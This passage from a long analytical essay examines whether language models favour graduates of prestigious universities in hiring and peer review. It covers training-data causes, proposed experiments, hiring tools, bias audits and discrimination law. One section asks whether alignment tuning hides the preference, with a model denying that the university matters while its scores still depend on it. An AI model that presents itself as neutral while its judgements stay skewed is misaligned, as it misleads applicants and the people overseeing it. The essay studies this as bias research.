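Some of what a model learns about universities will be true, for example that Ivy-Plus graduates are more likely to have very high incomes. Other associations will be distorted by who gets written about. The tenure pattern in the synthetic CVs is the most likely example, because it contradicts the national figures. The highly educated junior engineers that GPT-3.5 produced may be another. A model that used such distorted associations to judge applicants would start from the wrong average for each university, the same error described earlier for employers.

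A model could also copy the way people judge. People on careers forums tell students which universities count as "targets" for banks, and recruiters publish advice on what impresses them. A model trained on this text could learn to imitate a recruiter who gives extra credit for Harvard, even if it had learned that Harvard graduates perform no better. This kind of imitation is more plausible in hiring than in peer review. Most journals keep their reviews private. ICLR makes many reviews public but hides authors' names from reviewers, so those reviews should contain few examples of praise for an affiliation.

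A model might favour graduates of prestigious universities because it treats associations in its training text as evidence about them, or because it has copied a habit of favouring them. In the first case, the gap in scores should shrink as résumés become more detailed, and the model's estimates of graduates' careers should match real data only if the associations are accurate. In the second case, the gap could persist even when the résumés are detailed and the estimates are accurate. Researchers could test this by asking the same model to estimate how graduates of two universities perform, and then to score pairs of résumés that differ only in the university, with more detail in some pairs than in others.

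### Testing the explanation on the text itself

Ranjan and Gupta, Howell and colleagues and *Where Should I Study?* all point to training data as a cause, but none examined any. Outsiders can't examine the training data of most commercial models, because developers keep it private. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes the training text for its OLMo models, which makes several tests possible.

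The simplest method is to count the passages that give a software engineer's university, then compare Stanford's share in the text, in the model's personas and in the real workforce. If the personas matched the text more closely than they matched the workforce, the text would be the more likely source of the error. Counts have already been useful in studying factual knowledge. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered trivia questions much more accurately when many training documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer.

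Tracing a particular output to its sources is harder. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace tool finds training passages that match a model's output word for word, but a search for "a graduate of Stanford University" would return many passages with little indication of which ones affected the output. Influence functions estimate how much each training document raised or lowered the probability of an output. They might show whether rankings, biographies or hiring advice contributed most to the difference between a model's scores for Harvard and Bridgewater State. However, no short list of sources will explain the preference if it comes from small contributions by millions of documents.

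The strongest test is to change the text and train the model again. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020), Kellie Webster and colleagues swapped words such as "he" and "she" in the training text of an earlier type of language model, which weakened its associations between gender and occupation. A researcher could similarly swap "Harvard" and "Bridgewater State" throughout the training text. If the text causes the preference, the new model should favour Bridgewater State.

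Such a complete swap would not show which kind of document matters, and retraining a large model is expensive. A cheaper experiment would use two invented universities, which could not appear in any model's existing training data, and further train copies of one base model on made-up documents about them. One copy would be trained on rankings that put the first university far above the second. Another would be trained on biographies in which the first university's graduates appear ten times as often but are no more successful. A third would be trained on hiring advice that recommends the first university's graduates, alongside data showing that both groups perform equally well. Each copy would then score identical résumés from the two universities. If only the third copy favoured the first university, copied judgement would be the best explanation. If the second copy also did, frequency alone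 would matter more than the arithmetic implies. Using a base model would keep these effects separate from those of alignment tuning.

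## Whether alignment tuning removes the preference or hides it

Some researchers think that alignment tuning corrected models' treatment of race and gender but left their preference for prestigious universities unchanged. Others suspect that it only made the preference harder to see. Testing either claim requires comparing a model before and after tuning.

Tuning could have had any of four effects:

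| Hypothesis | Preference in the tuned model, compared with its base model | What else we would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning removed it | Much weaker on every measure | Swapping universities changes no more decisions than a harmless edit |
| Tuning hid it | Weaker in visible answers, unchanged in probabilities and indirect tests | The model denies that the university matters, but its judgements still depend on it |
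| Tuning never addressed it | About as strong | The effects of race and gender change, but the effect of prestige does not |
| Tuning strengthened it | Stronger | The human or AI feedback used in tuning rewards answers that favour prestigious universities |

A base model follows instructions poorly, so its choices are partly random and everything on a résumé seems to matter less than it does after tuning. A fairer test compares the weight of the university with the weight of something else, such as experience. If a Harvard degree counts as much as four extra months of experience both before and after tuning, then tuning has not changed the preference, even if the gap in points has doubled.

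### What soft ratings reveal

The main evidence for a hidden preference comes from Macharla Vasu and colleagues. They compared the scores a model printed (hard ratings) with probability-weighted averages to two decimal places (soft ratings). With Ministral 8B, the higher-ranked institution won 4.3 per cent of comparisons on hard ratings and 68.6 per cent on soft ratings. They suggest that tuning can make a model look neutral while its "internal scoring remains heavily skewed".

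The comparison looks very different without the ties. These are the results for accepted papers from three of the models:

| Model | Hard ratings: higher-ranked wins / lower-ranked wins | Soft ratings: higher-ranked wins / lower-ranked wins | Higher-ranked share without ties, hard | Higher-ranked share without ties, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% / 1.5% | 68.6% / 26.6% | 74% | 72% |
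| QwQ 32B | 22.7% / 9.8% | 49.8% / 29.6% | 70% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% / 1.1% | 56.8% / 27.7% | 61% | 67% |

Soft ratings rarely tie, because a difference of 0.01 decides a comparison. Both groups of institutions therefore win far more often than under hard ratings, and for Ministral the balance between them hardly changes. Seven models had soft ratings for both accepted and rejected papers. In twelve of the fourteen resulting cases, the soft ratings favoured the higher-ranked institutions less strongly than the hard ratings did. The exceptions were the two Llama 3.1 models on accepted papers, where fewer than 5 per cent of the hard ratings differed.

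A small preference can produce Ministral's figures without anything being hidden. If a prestigious affiliation raised every paper's soft rating by 0.03 points, the higher-ranked institution would win every comparison on soft ratings. But the hard rating would change only for papers already close to the next whole number, about three in a hundred. That would give higher-ranked institutions a net lead of about 3 percentage points on hard ratings, close to the 2.8 points found for Ministral.

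The soft ratings are still useful because they show how widespread the preference is. On hard ratings alone, Ministral's preference for higher-ranked institutions could have come from a few odd papers, but it persisted on soft ratings, where nearly all the comparisons counted. By contrast, among accepted papers attributed to MIT, most of its apparent preference for women disappeared, as they won 76 per cent of the untied comparisons on hard ratings but only 54 per cent on soft ratings.

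Soft ratings also can't show what a model preferred before tuning, because tuning changes the probabilities that both kinds of rating come from. To find out whether tuning hid a preference, researchers would need to compare the tuned model's average gap in soft ratings, in points, with its base model's.

In some of the reviews, the models don't seem to be hiding a preference. One review commented, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign", referring to Carnegie Mellon University. In a few others, a model guessed that a paper from a little-known institution was the author's first submission and scored it slightly more generously. Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that fairness tuning may explain this generosity. They may be right, but the base model might have been as generous without it.

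### Why names and universities may differ

The idea that alignment tuning never addressed prestige rests mostly on comparing the effects of universities and personal names. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache found an average prestige effect of 0.185 points but no reliable effect of the candidate's name. They conclude that alignment training eliminated measurable discrimination by name but did not address prestige. Howell and colleagues make a similar argument about peer review, and Iso and colleagues' count of education effects is often cited in support.

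Experiments on race and gender suggest that something has changed models' behaviour. Gaebler and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and an interview transcript. They made eight versions of each application to signal different combinations of race and gender, and asked eight models to summarise the candidate and give a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the request, left out the interview, or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia.

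Human employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's audit favoured white applicants, so these models were not simply copying them. Gao and colleagues found a similar reversal across generations of models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, but ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points in Claude 3 Haiku. Models that favoured Black candidates also tended to favour women, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign that alignment tuning shifted both preferences together.

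But OpenAI had also tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, so this comparison is between different kinds of tuning, and the models also differ in size and pretraining text. The two studies' results for GPT-3.5 differ too: it favoured women and minority candidates for teaching jobs in one and white men for entry-level corporate jobs in the other. The job, the wording of the request or the exact version of the model may matter as much as the model's generation.

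Even if tuning did change how models treat race and gender, the contrast with universities could have another explanation. A university is part of a candidate's qualifications and a surname is not, so a model with no fairness training might still respond more to the university. The evidence on names is also less precise than the word "eliminated" implies. The models in Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache's study scored candidates with an Arabic name 0.094 points higher than those with an English one, with a confidence interval from −0.015 to 0.204. The upper end of that interval is larger than the average prestige effect.

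If a tuned model has a prestige gap of 0.185 points, its base model's gap could have been 0.4 points, in which case tuning removed about half of the preference, or 0.05 points, in which case tuning greatly strengthened it. The contrast with names is consistent with both possibilities, as well as with the hypothesis that tuning never addressed prestige.

### What developers test

The tests that developers commonly use make that hypothesis plausible, because they concentrate on groups that discrimination law protects. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published results on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people in ambiguous situations. BBQ covers nine traits, including race, religion, disability and socioeconomic status, but it does not compare graduates of different universities. Anthropic's DiscrimEval has the model make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and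 varies the person's age, race and gender. OpenAI's First-Person Fairness test varies the user's name and checks whether the answers contain harmful stereotypes.

A model could therefore do well on all three tests and still have a large prestige gap. Tuning may still have affected the gap, because developers also train models to give reasons for their judgements and to follow an employer's criteria. Either kind of training might unintentionally change how much a university's name counts.

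### Models before and after tuning

Researchers suspect that tuning hides preferences mainly because of two well-known experiments on race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models similar statements in African American English and in standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, sentenced them to death more often. Yet when asked directly about Black people, the newer models gave mostly favourable descriptions. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues similarly found that eight tuned models rejected stereotypes when asked about them but reproduced them in word-association tasks.

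Bai and colleagues tested only tuned models, and the models that Hofmann and colleagues compared differed in more than their tuning. Later experiments came closer to isolating the effect of tuning. In *Aligning to What?* (2025), researchers tuned their own models and found that covert bias was present after pretraining and hardly changed, whichever tuning method or data they used. In *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025), two small Llama 3.2 models showed less explicit bias as they were tuned, with almost none left in the larger model, but their implicit bias stayed roughly constant.

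Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found that alignment tuning could even increase implicit bias. They compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B on two tasks. In the first, they asked each version whether it agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons or negative words. In the second, they asked it to pair "black" and "white" with such words. An unbiased model would link "black" to the negative ones about half the time.

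| Task | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the negative link | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Makes the negative link itself | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Sun and colleagues argue that tuning discourages racial stereotypes only when a model detects that the subject is race, and that the tuned model treated "black" and "white" as colours. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the tuned model linked the Black names with negative words only 38.5 per cent of the time. They also altered the internal activity of a smaller Llama 3 model so that it represented the two words as races, and the negative pairings fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. Both results support their explanation, but they would also make sense if the model had simply learned that people use the colour black to stand for guilt and evil. In that case, the 91.4 per cent would overstate its racial bias.

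These experiments show that a tuned model's unbiased answer to a direct question is weak evidence that the bias is gone. They are less informative about universities, because "Harvard" is rarely ambiguous and tuned models openly rank it above Bridgewater State, so they aren't denying a belief that an indirect test could reveal. The closest equivalent would be a model that advises employers to ignore the university and then scores the Harvard graduate higher.

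The most relevant comparison is in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026). Wang, Shen and Thaler tested 29 models, including ten pairs of a base model and its tuned version, on jobs in 177 occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications, whose résumés stated their gender, race and disability status. The researchers report that tuning increased women's advantage by 396 per cent, Black candidates' advantage by 413 per cent and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152 per cent.

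Tuning also increased the weight of every qualification, because the base models chose almost at random. The table gives each characteristic's effect on the log odds of being chosen, and the equivalent in years of education.

| Characteristic | Log odds, base | Log odds, tuned | Years of education, base | Years of education, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman rather than man | +0.026 | +0.126 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
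| Black rather than white | +0.019 | +0.096 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Disabled rather than not disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | −1.6 | −0.9 |
| One more year of education | +0.021 | +0.097 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Measured in years of education, the advantages of women and Black candidates barely changed, and the disability penalty shrank. This conversion is rough because the base models' estimates are small and uncertain, but using years of work experience instead gives the same pattern. The amplification that Wang and colleagues report is real, since an employer who uses a tuned model will see the larger effects. But much of it seems to come from tuned models doing the whole task more consistently, rather than from their learning to treat race or gender as more important.

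The résumés gave the subject and dates of each degree but no university. If a university's name behaved like a year of education, tuning would make the prestige gap about 4.5 times as large in log odds without changing its relative importance. A researcher who looked only at the raw gap would wrongly conclude that tuning had strengthened the preference.

The base models also slightly favoured women and Black candidates, so on this task tuning had no discrimination against either group to remove. This weakens the argument that name effects are small in tuned models because of the tuning. However, Wang and colleagues did not test names, which might have different effects from openly stated race and gender.

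They also examined the tuning data for the Allen Institute's Olmo 3. Of 110,295 conversations about safety, 5.8 per cent mentioned gender, 5.1 per cent race and 4.6 per cent disability. Conversations that argued for a group's equal standing were 34 per cent rarer for disability than for gender, which might help explain why tuned models treated disabled candidates less well. Three groups are too few to establish that. But researchers could use the same method to count conversations about judging people by their university. If they found almost none, the hypothesis that tuning never addressed prestige would be more convincing.

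### How feedback could strengthen the preference

In a common form of tuning, people or AI systems compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer they will prefer. For each pair, the reward model's training minimises

loss = −log σ(reward of the preferred answer − reward of the rejected answer)

where σ converts the difference in rewards into a probability between 0 and 1. The developers then train the language model to write answers that earn high rewards. If raters are more easily persuaded by praise for a Harvard graduate than by the same praise for a Bridgewater State graduate, the reward model can learn this and pass it on.

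One widely used training method, called GRPO, compares several answers to the same request and encourages those with above-average rewards. Suppose a model is assessing one résumé under two university names, and the reward model gives these invented rewards:

| Assessment | Harvard | Bridgewater State |
|---|---|---|
| "Strong candidate" | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| "Promising but unproven" | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Training would push the model towards the first assessment for the Harvard graduate and the second for the Bridgewater State graduate. But if the reward model had given every Bridgewater State answer 0.3 less than the matching Harvard answer, training would treat the two graduates alike, because GRPO only compares rewards for answers to the same request. The university's name affects training when it changes which answer the reward model scores higher.

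Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, found something similar for race and gender. A popular reward model, Skywork, gave the same answer a higher reward when the request mentioned a white person or a man. Ordinary training against a reward model improved answers overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups.

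The direction of a reward model's bias can depend on who supplied the preferences it was trained on. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) tested reward models by adding a short statement of identity to otherwise identical text. Models trained on Reddit votes preferred text that identified a woman over text that identified a man, and generally preferred Black identities to white ones, whereas models trained on a dataset from Anthropic tended to prefer white identities. Models trained on feedback from a careers forum might similarly prefer famous universities more strongly than models trained on feedback from people who have never hired anyone.

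Tuning can teach a model to favour prestige even if the raters don't care about it. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied twelve models that searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers. The models favoured some websites over others, even when the items met the same requirements. When an item from a favoured website met one requirement fewer than an item from a disfavoured one, the models typically still chose it 68 per cent of the time. When the worse item came from the disfavoured website, they chose it only 2 per cent of the time.

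To find out how such a preference could arise, Song and colleagues trained models directly on pairs of better and worse items. When the better item came more often from a particular website, the models learned to prefer that website. Balancing the pairs reduced an existing preference. Likewise, if the stronger résumés in a developer's tuning data list Harvard more often, a model could learn to treat the name as a sign of quality, even if every rater judged only the candidates' skills.

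Existing tests of reward models would probably miss a preference for prestigious universities. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a benchmark that checks seven superficial influences on reward models (length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness) but not university prestige.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared how a base model and its tuned version respond when university names are swapped, or to have run the same test on a reward model. The claims that tuning hides the preference for prestigious universities, or that it corrected other biases but missed this one, are therefore untested.

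Olmo 3 would suit the experiment because the Allen Institute has released versions from several stages of its training. A base model may not answer a request for a score, so researchers could show each version a few résumés with scores attached, then a new résumé followed by "Score:". They would vary the years of experience and the university separately, using many universities, and measure noise with edits that shouldn't affect the score. They could then use the probability of each score to calculate how many months of experience a prestigious university was worth at each stage.

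If that figure stayed at four months throughout, tuning would have left the preference unchanged. If it fell to zero, and the preference fell equally in tasks that are harder to monitor, such as choosing between two close candidates or writing a reference, tuning would have removed it. A preference that disappeared from the scores but persisted in those tasks would be the best evidence that tuning had hidden it. If the figure rose, feedback would be a possible cause, and comparing the stages would show whether the rise happened while the model was learning from example answers or from preferences between answers.

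Researchers could test directly whether human feedback strengthens the preference. They could ask raters to compare assessments of the same candidates, showing university names to only half of the raters, and then tune two copies of one base model, one on each group's choices. If only the copy tuned on choices from raters who saw the names came to favour Harvard graduates more strongly, the raters' view of universities would be the likely cause, and developers could avoid the problem by hiding the names from raters.

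## Hiring tools in use, bias audits and the law

When employers use a language model to assess job applicants, it is usually part of a vendor's product that the employer has configured, and recruiters may or may not follow its recommendations. No published study appears to have tested a hiring product in use by swapping the university names on applications, so the evidence from real workplaces is indirect.

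### What the tools read

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) reports that 90 per cent of American employers use AI screening tools. That figure comes from a 2021 report, which counted any software that filters or ranks applicants. The report came out before ChatGPT, so it can't show how many employers use language models. A 2025 survey by SHRM, an American association of human resources managers, suggests that only about one organisation in ten used AI to screen résumés. In that survey, 43 per cent of organisations used AI in human resources, 51 per cent of those used it in recruiting, and 44 per cent of that group used it to screen résumés. The share has probably grown since.

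Some of these tools receive the applicant's university. The recruitment platform Talenteria (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-5 models and says its AI always processes the full text of a CV. Education was one of its default scoring criteria until a recent update, and the software now takes more specific criteria from each job description. LOD's *AI Recruitment Information*, a notice to applicants, lists educational background among the data its AI processes to score candidates, typically from 0 to 100.

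Other tools may use less of the résumé. According to its *Automated Screening Notice*, Forthstar removes names, email addresses and photographs before scoring, and tries to remove other details that might cause bias. The notice doesn't specify whether these include universities. Workday, a large supplier of recruitment software, offers a feature that extracts skills from the résumé and the job advertisement and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. A university's name might have little effect on this rating, but nobody outside the company has published a test of this.

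For *Humanless Resources*, the campaign group Privacy International tested Talenteria and another platform, Manatal, in January and February 2026. Two staff members each sent the same CV to ten identical job listings. Both platforms gave identical applications different scores. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to turn an interview into a rejection. The researchers had told the platform to reject candidates who scored below 6 out of 10 and to offer the job to those above 9 (Privacy International, *Technical Annex*, 2026). When scores vary this much, a single pair of applications from Harvard and Bridgewater State graduates would reveal very little about whether the platform favours either university.

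Both platforms also gave higher scores to CVs that ChatGPT wrote than to the applicants' own, though the ChatGPT versions left out the names of universities and employers. But ChatGPT had also copied the language of the job advertisement, so the comparison can't show how much the names affected the scores. Talenteria replied that a CV tailored to the advertisement contains more matching terms, and that it had updated its models and scoring since the test.

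### One vendor and 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of hiring algorithms in use, examined records from a single vendor, pymetrics, of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, a model compared their play with that of at least 50 current employees and either recommended them or did not. The study did not involve language models or résumés, so it provides no direct evidence about university prestige, but it shows how results can accumulate when one vendor screens applicants for many employers.

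The researchers looked for adverse impact using the American "four-fifths rule", under which a hiring practice deserves scrutiny if one group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate relative to white applicants, all jobs pooled | 90% | 91% |
| Share of jobs with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
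| Share of the group's applications that went to those jobs | 25.9% | 14.7% |

The figures pass the test easily when pooled, but fail it for many individual jobs. If a tool favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, the two effects can cancel out in the total. The researchers could not observe whom the same employers would have chosen without the tools, so Stanford HAI goes too far when it says the study shows that the tools "increase racial bias".

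Some applicants were also not recommended for any job they applied for, including 10 per cent of those who applied for four jobs and 4 per cent of those who applied for ten. The models turned down about 42 per cent of applications on average, so if the decisions had been independent, only about 3 per cent of people who applied for four jobs would have been turned down for all of them. One reason for the difference is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days. In some cases, two employers also used the same model.

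Independent human recruiters would also repeatedly reject weak candidates, and Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of how good the applicants were. They compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, where repeated rejection was about as common as expected by chance. But that experiment used résumés designed to be equally appealing, so the companies had little reason to agree about them. Recruiters judging real applicants would probably also agree more often than expected by chance.

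### When employers share a model

Employers that choose different language models may still reject the same people. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, then compared some of the ratings with their own. When one model rated a candidate higher than the researchers did, the others tended to do so as well. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these errors was about 0.65, where 1 is a perfect correlation. More accurate models made even more similar errors.

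The researchers then simulated 20 firms filling the same kind of job, each of which interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If all the firms used the same model, three-quarters of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked one of the 20 models at random, about 20 per cent got none. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3 per cent. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable, so rejecting them was not necessarily a mistake.

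Sharing a model also had an advantage in these simulations, because successful applicants received several offers and could choose a firm they liked. When each firm had one post to fill, the same number of people found jobs whichever method the firms used. However, firms that shared a model were less likely to hire the best candidates, and sending more applications helped applicants much less. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made someone about twice as likely to find a job when all the firms used the same model, compared with seven times as likely when the firms ranked people at random.

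Kim and colleagues did not vary the university, but arithmetic shows how a shared model could affect a prestige gap. In the earlier cut-off example, a prestigious university raised an applicant's chance of an interview from 16 to 24 per cent. The table shows the chance of at least one interview if employers judge independently and if they all use the same score and cut-off.

| Applications sent | Independent judgements: prestigious / other | One shared score: prestigious / other |
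|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% / 16% | 24% / 16% |
| 10 | 94% / 83% | 24% / 16% |
| 20 | 99.6% / 97% | 24% / 16% |

If employers judge applicants independently, a Bridgewater State graduate can make up for almost all of the disadvantage by applying to more of them. Sharing one score doesn't strengthen the preference, but an applicant whose university's name puts them just below the cut-off then falls below it at every employer, so more applications don't help.

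Real labour markets fall somewhere between the two columns. Employers write different job descriptions and set different cut-offs, and the random variation that Privacy International found would give some applicants a second chance. But a preference for prestigious universities, unlike random variation, does not average out over many applications. Using a variety of models might not remove it either, since all nine models in the peer-review experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues favoured the higher-ranked institutions.

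### Whether recruiters correct the tool

Vendors often point out that a person makes the final decision, but this protects applicants only if that person is willing to disagree with the software. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, warns in its *AI in recruitment outcomes report* that recruiters may base decisions on AI scores with limited scientific validity.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested how people respond to racially biased AI recommendations. They asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates for various jobs. Two white candidates and two from another racial group were equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was unqualified. Without AI recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants chose the two groups at similar rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants followed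 them up to 90 per cent of the time, whichever group that was.

The participants were not choosing their own colleagues, and professional recruiters may be more independent. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which recruiters with fewer applications shortlisted between 18 and 31 per cent of the candidates ranked in the bottom half. Recruiters can hardly do this when a job attracts 2,400 applications, the average in the pymetrics data, because nobody can read them all.

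Overruling a tool does not always improve the result. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied firms that used a job test to recommend applicants. Managers who made more exceptions to the recommendations hired workers who left sooner. But Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of a large company by Moa Bursell and Lambros Roumbanis, in which human judgements became more discriminatory when recruiters worked with algorithmic recommendations.

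No comparable experiment has tested whether people correct a preference for prestigious universities. They may be less likely to correct it than a racial preference, because many of them share it and a degree from such a university looks like a legitimate reason to rank a candidate highly.

### A university's name in a lending model

The best-documented dispute about university data in a working system concerns loans. Upstart, an American company, uses machine learning to help banks decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate, and its model's inputs included applicants' education. The Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, requested quotes from Upstart for a five-year, $30,000 loan, changing only the hypothetical borrower's university. It published the results in *Educational Redlining* in February 2020. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have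 paid almost $3,500 more over the life of the loan than a graduate of New York University. A graduate of New Mexico State, which has many Hispanic students, would have paid about $1,700 more.

This was a counterfactual swap on a commercial system, and the gaps were large enough to matter to a borrower. But the test covered only three universities and one financial profile, too few to establish a general pattern. Upstart disputed the report's conclusions and argued that its model widened access to credit. In tests the federal consumer finance regulator described in 2019, the model approved 27 per cent more applicants than a traditional one, at average interest rates 16 per cent lower. That was a serious point in the model's favour, but a model can improve on an older one and still treat Howard graduates unfairly.

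Upstart stopped grouping universities by their students' average admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the groups so that universities serving mainly minority students would not be at a disadvantage overall. In December 2020, Upstart, the campaign group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed that the law firm Relman Colfax would monitor the model independently.

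Relman Colfax published four reports on Upstart's model between 2021 and 2024. It found that the model approved Black applicants substantially less often than white applicants, but found no comparable disparity in interest rates. The firm tested the whole model, which used many variables, so its results do not show how much of the disparity came from university data. It then looked for alternative models that would reduce the disparity and still predict repayment well. In the final report, Relman Colfax and Upstart could not agree on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up. Relman Colfax argued that an alternative should count as comparable if its accuracy fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original model's, but Upstart did not accept this.

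Employers could face the same disagreement. Lenders can check their predictions against repayments, but most employers have no measure as clear of whether they hired the right person.

### When preferring a university is illegal

American law generally allows employers to prefer graduates of prestigious universities. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and other federal laws cover age and disability, but none covers the university a person attended. To challenge this preference, a rejected graduate of a less prestigious university such as Bridgewater State would usually have to show that it harms a protected group.

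The Supreme Court made such claims possible in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma for all but the lowest-paid category of jobs at a power station in North Carolina. In that state, 34 per cent of white men and 12 per cent of Black men had finished high school. Employees without diplomas who had been hired earlier did these jobs satisfactorily. The court ruled that a requirement that disproportionately excludes Black applicants, an effect lawyers call disparate impact, is illegal if the employer cannot show that the requirement relates to job performance, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

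Under current law, the applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business, but the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity. An employer that strongly prefers certain universities might struggle to defend that preference, because there is little evidence that their graduates do better work. But if the prestige gap is small, the applicant probably couldn't show that it causes a disparity in the first place.

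Suppose 10 per cent of white applicants and 5 per cent of Black applicants attended prestigious universities, and the groups are otherwise identical.

| Employer's practice | White applicants interviewed | Black applicants interviewed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestigious university raises the chance from 16% to 24% | 16.8% | 16.4% | 0.98 |
| Interviews every graduate of a prestigious university and nobody else | 10% | 5% | 0.50 |

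The first employer easily passes the four-fifths rule and the second fails it. With these proportions, graduates of prestigious universities would have to be almost eight times as likely as others to get an interview before the ratio fell below 0.8. The rule can therefore detect a strict list of universities, but will almost always miss a preference of the size found in experiments on language models.

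Federal agencies are also less likely to bring such cases now. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered these agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws. Individuals can still sue, because an executive order does not change the law.

The leading lawsuit about AI in hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software, then sued the company, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together. Lin reasoned that they shared a central question, whether Workday's recommendation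 system had a disparate impact on older people, even though employers might weigh its recommendations differently.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the court on 10 November 2026 to make them sue individually, and the judge will hear the request on 9 March 2027. The company argues there is no evidence its AI scored most of them. It also says the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and almost 500 that had not.

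Workday has also argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't allow job applicants to bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have accepted this position. Lin disagreed, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 the judge refused to let the company appeal immediately. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminates against anyone.

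None of the claims concerns university prestige. If one did, the plaintiffs would need data on how the software treated each university and on applicants' race or another protected trait. Even in this case, Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages.

### What a New York audit must test

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor must compare outcomes by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that scores applicants, the calculation is

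impact ratio = share of the group scoring above the median ÷ the same share for the highest-scoring group

The law sets no minimum ratio, so no result counts as failing the audit. It does not require auditors to examine age, disability, social class or university, or to test whether changing a detail in an application changes its score. A tool's preference for Harvard graduates might therefore not show up in an audit unless it also produced a noticeable difference by race or sex. Employers must tell applicants which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. This could reveal that the tool considers education, but not how much weight it gives to a particular university.

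Auditors can also combine data from many employers. Bommasani and colleagues note that the calculation in the city's guidance appears to merge different jobs, the method that made adverse impact disappear from the pymetrics data. They recommend that auditors calculate ratios separately for each job.

Many employers publish no audit. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found audit reports from 18 of 391 employers. This does not prove that the others broke the law, since some may not have used tools it covers. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but the city has rarely used its powers. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had found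 one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 potential ones in the same group.

### Social origin and the newer AI laws

European law comes closer to covering university prestige. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on any ground, including "social origin", "property" and "birth". A rejected applicant might argue that a preference for expensive universities discriminates by social origin. But the Charter mainly binds EU institutions, and national governments when they apply EU law. The EU directives that govern private employers cover sex, race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, but not social origin. Applicants would therefore have a difficult case against a private company unless their country's law went further.

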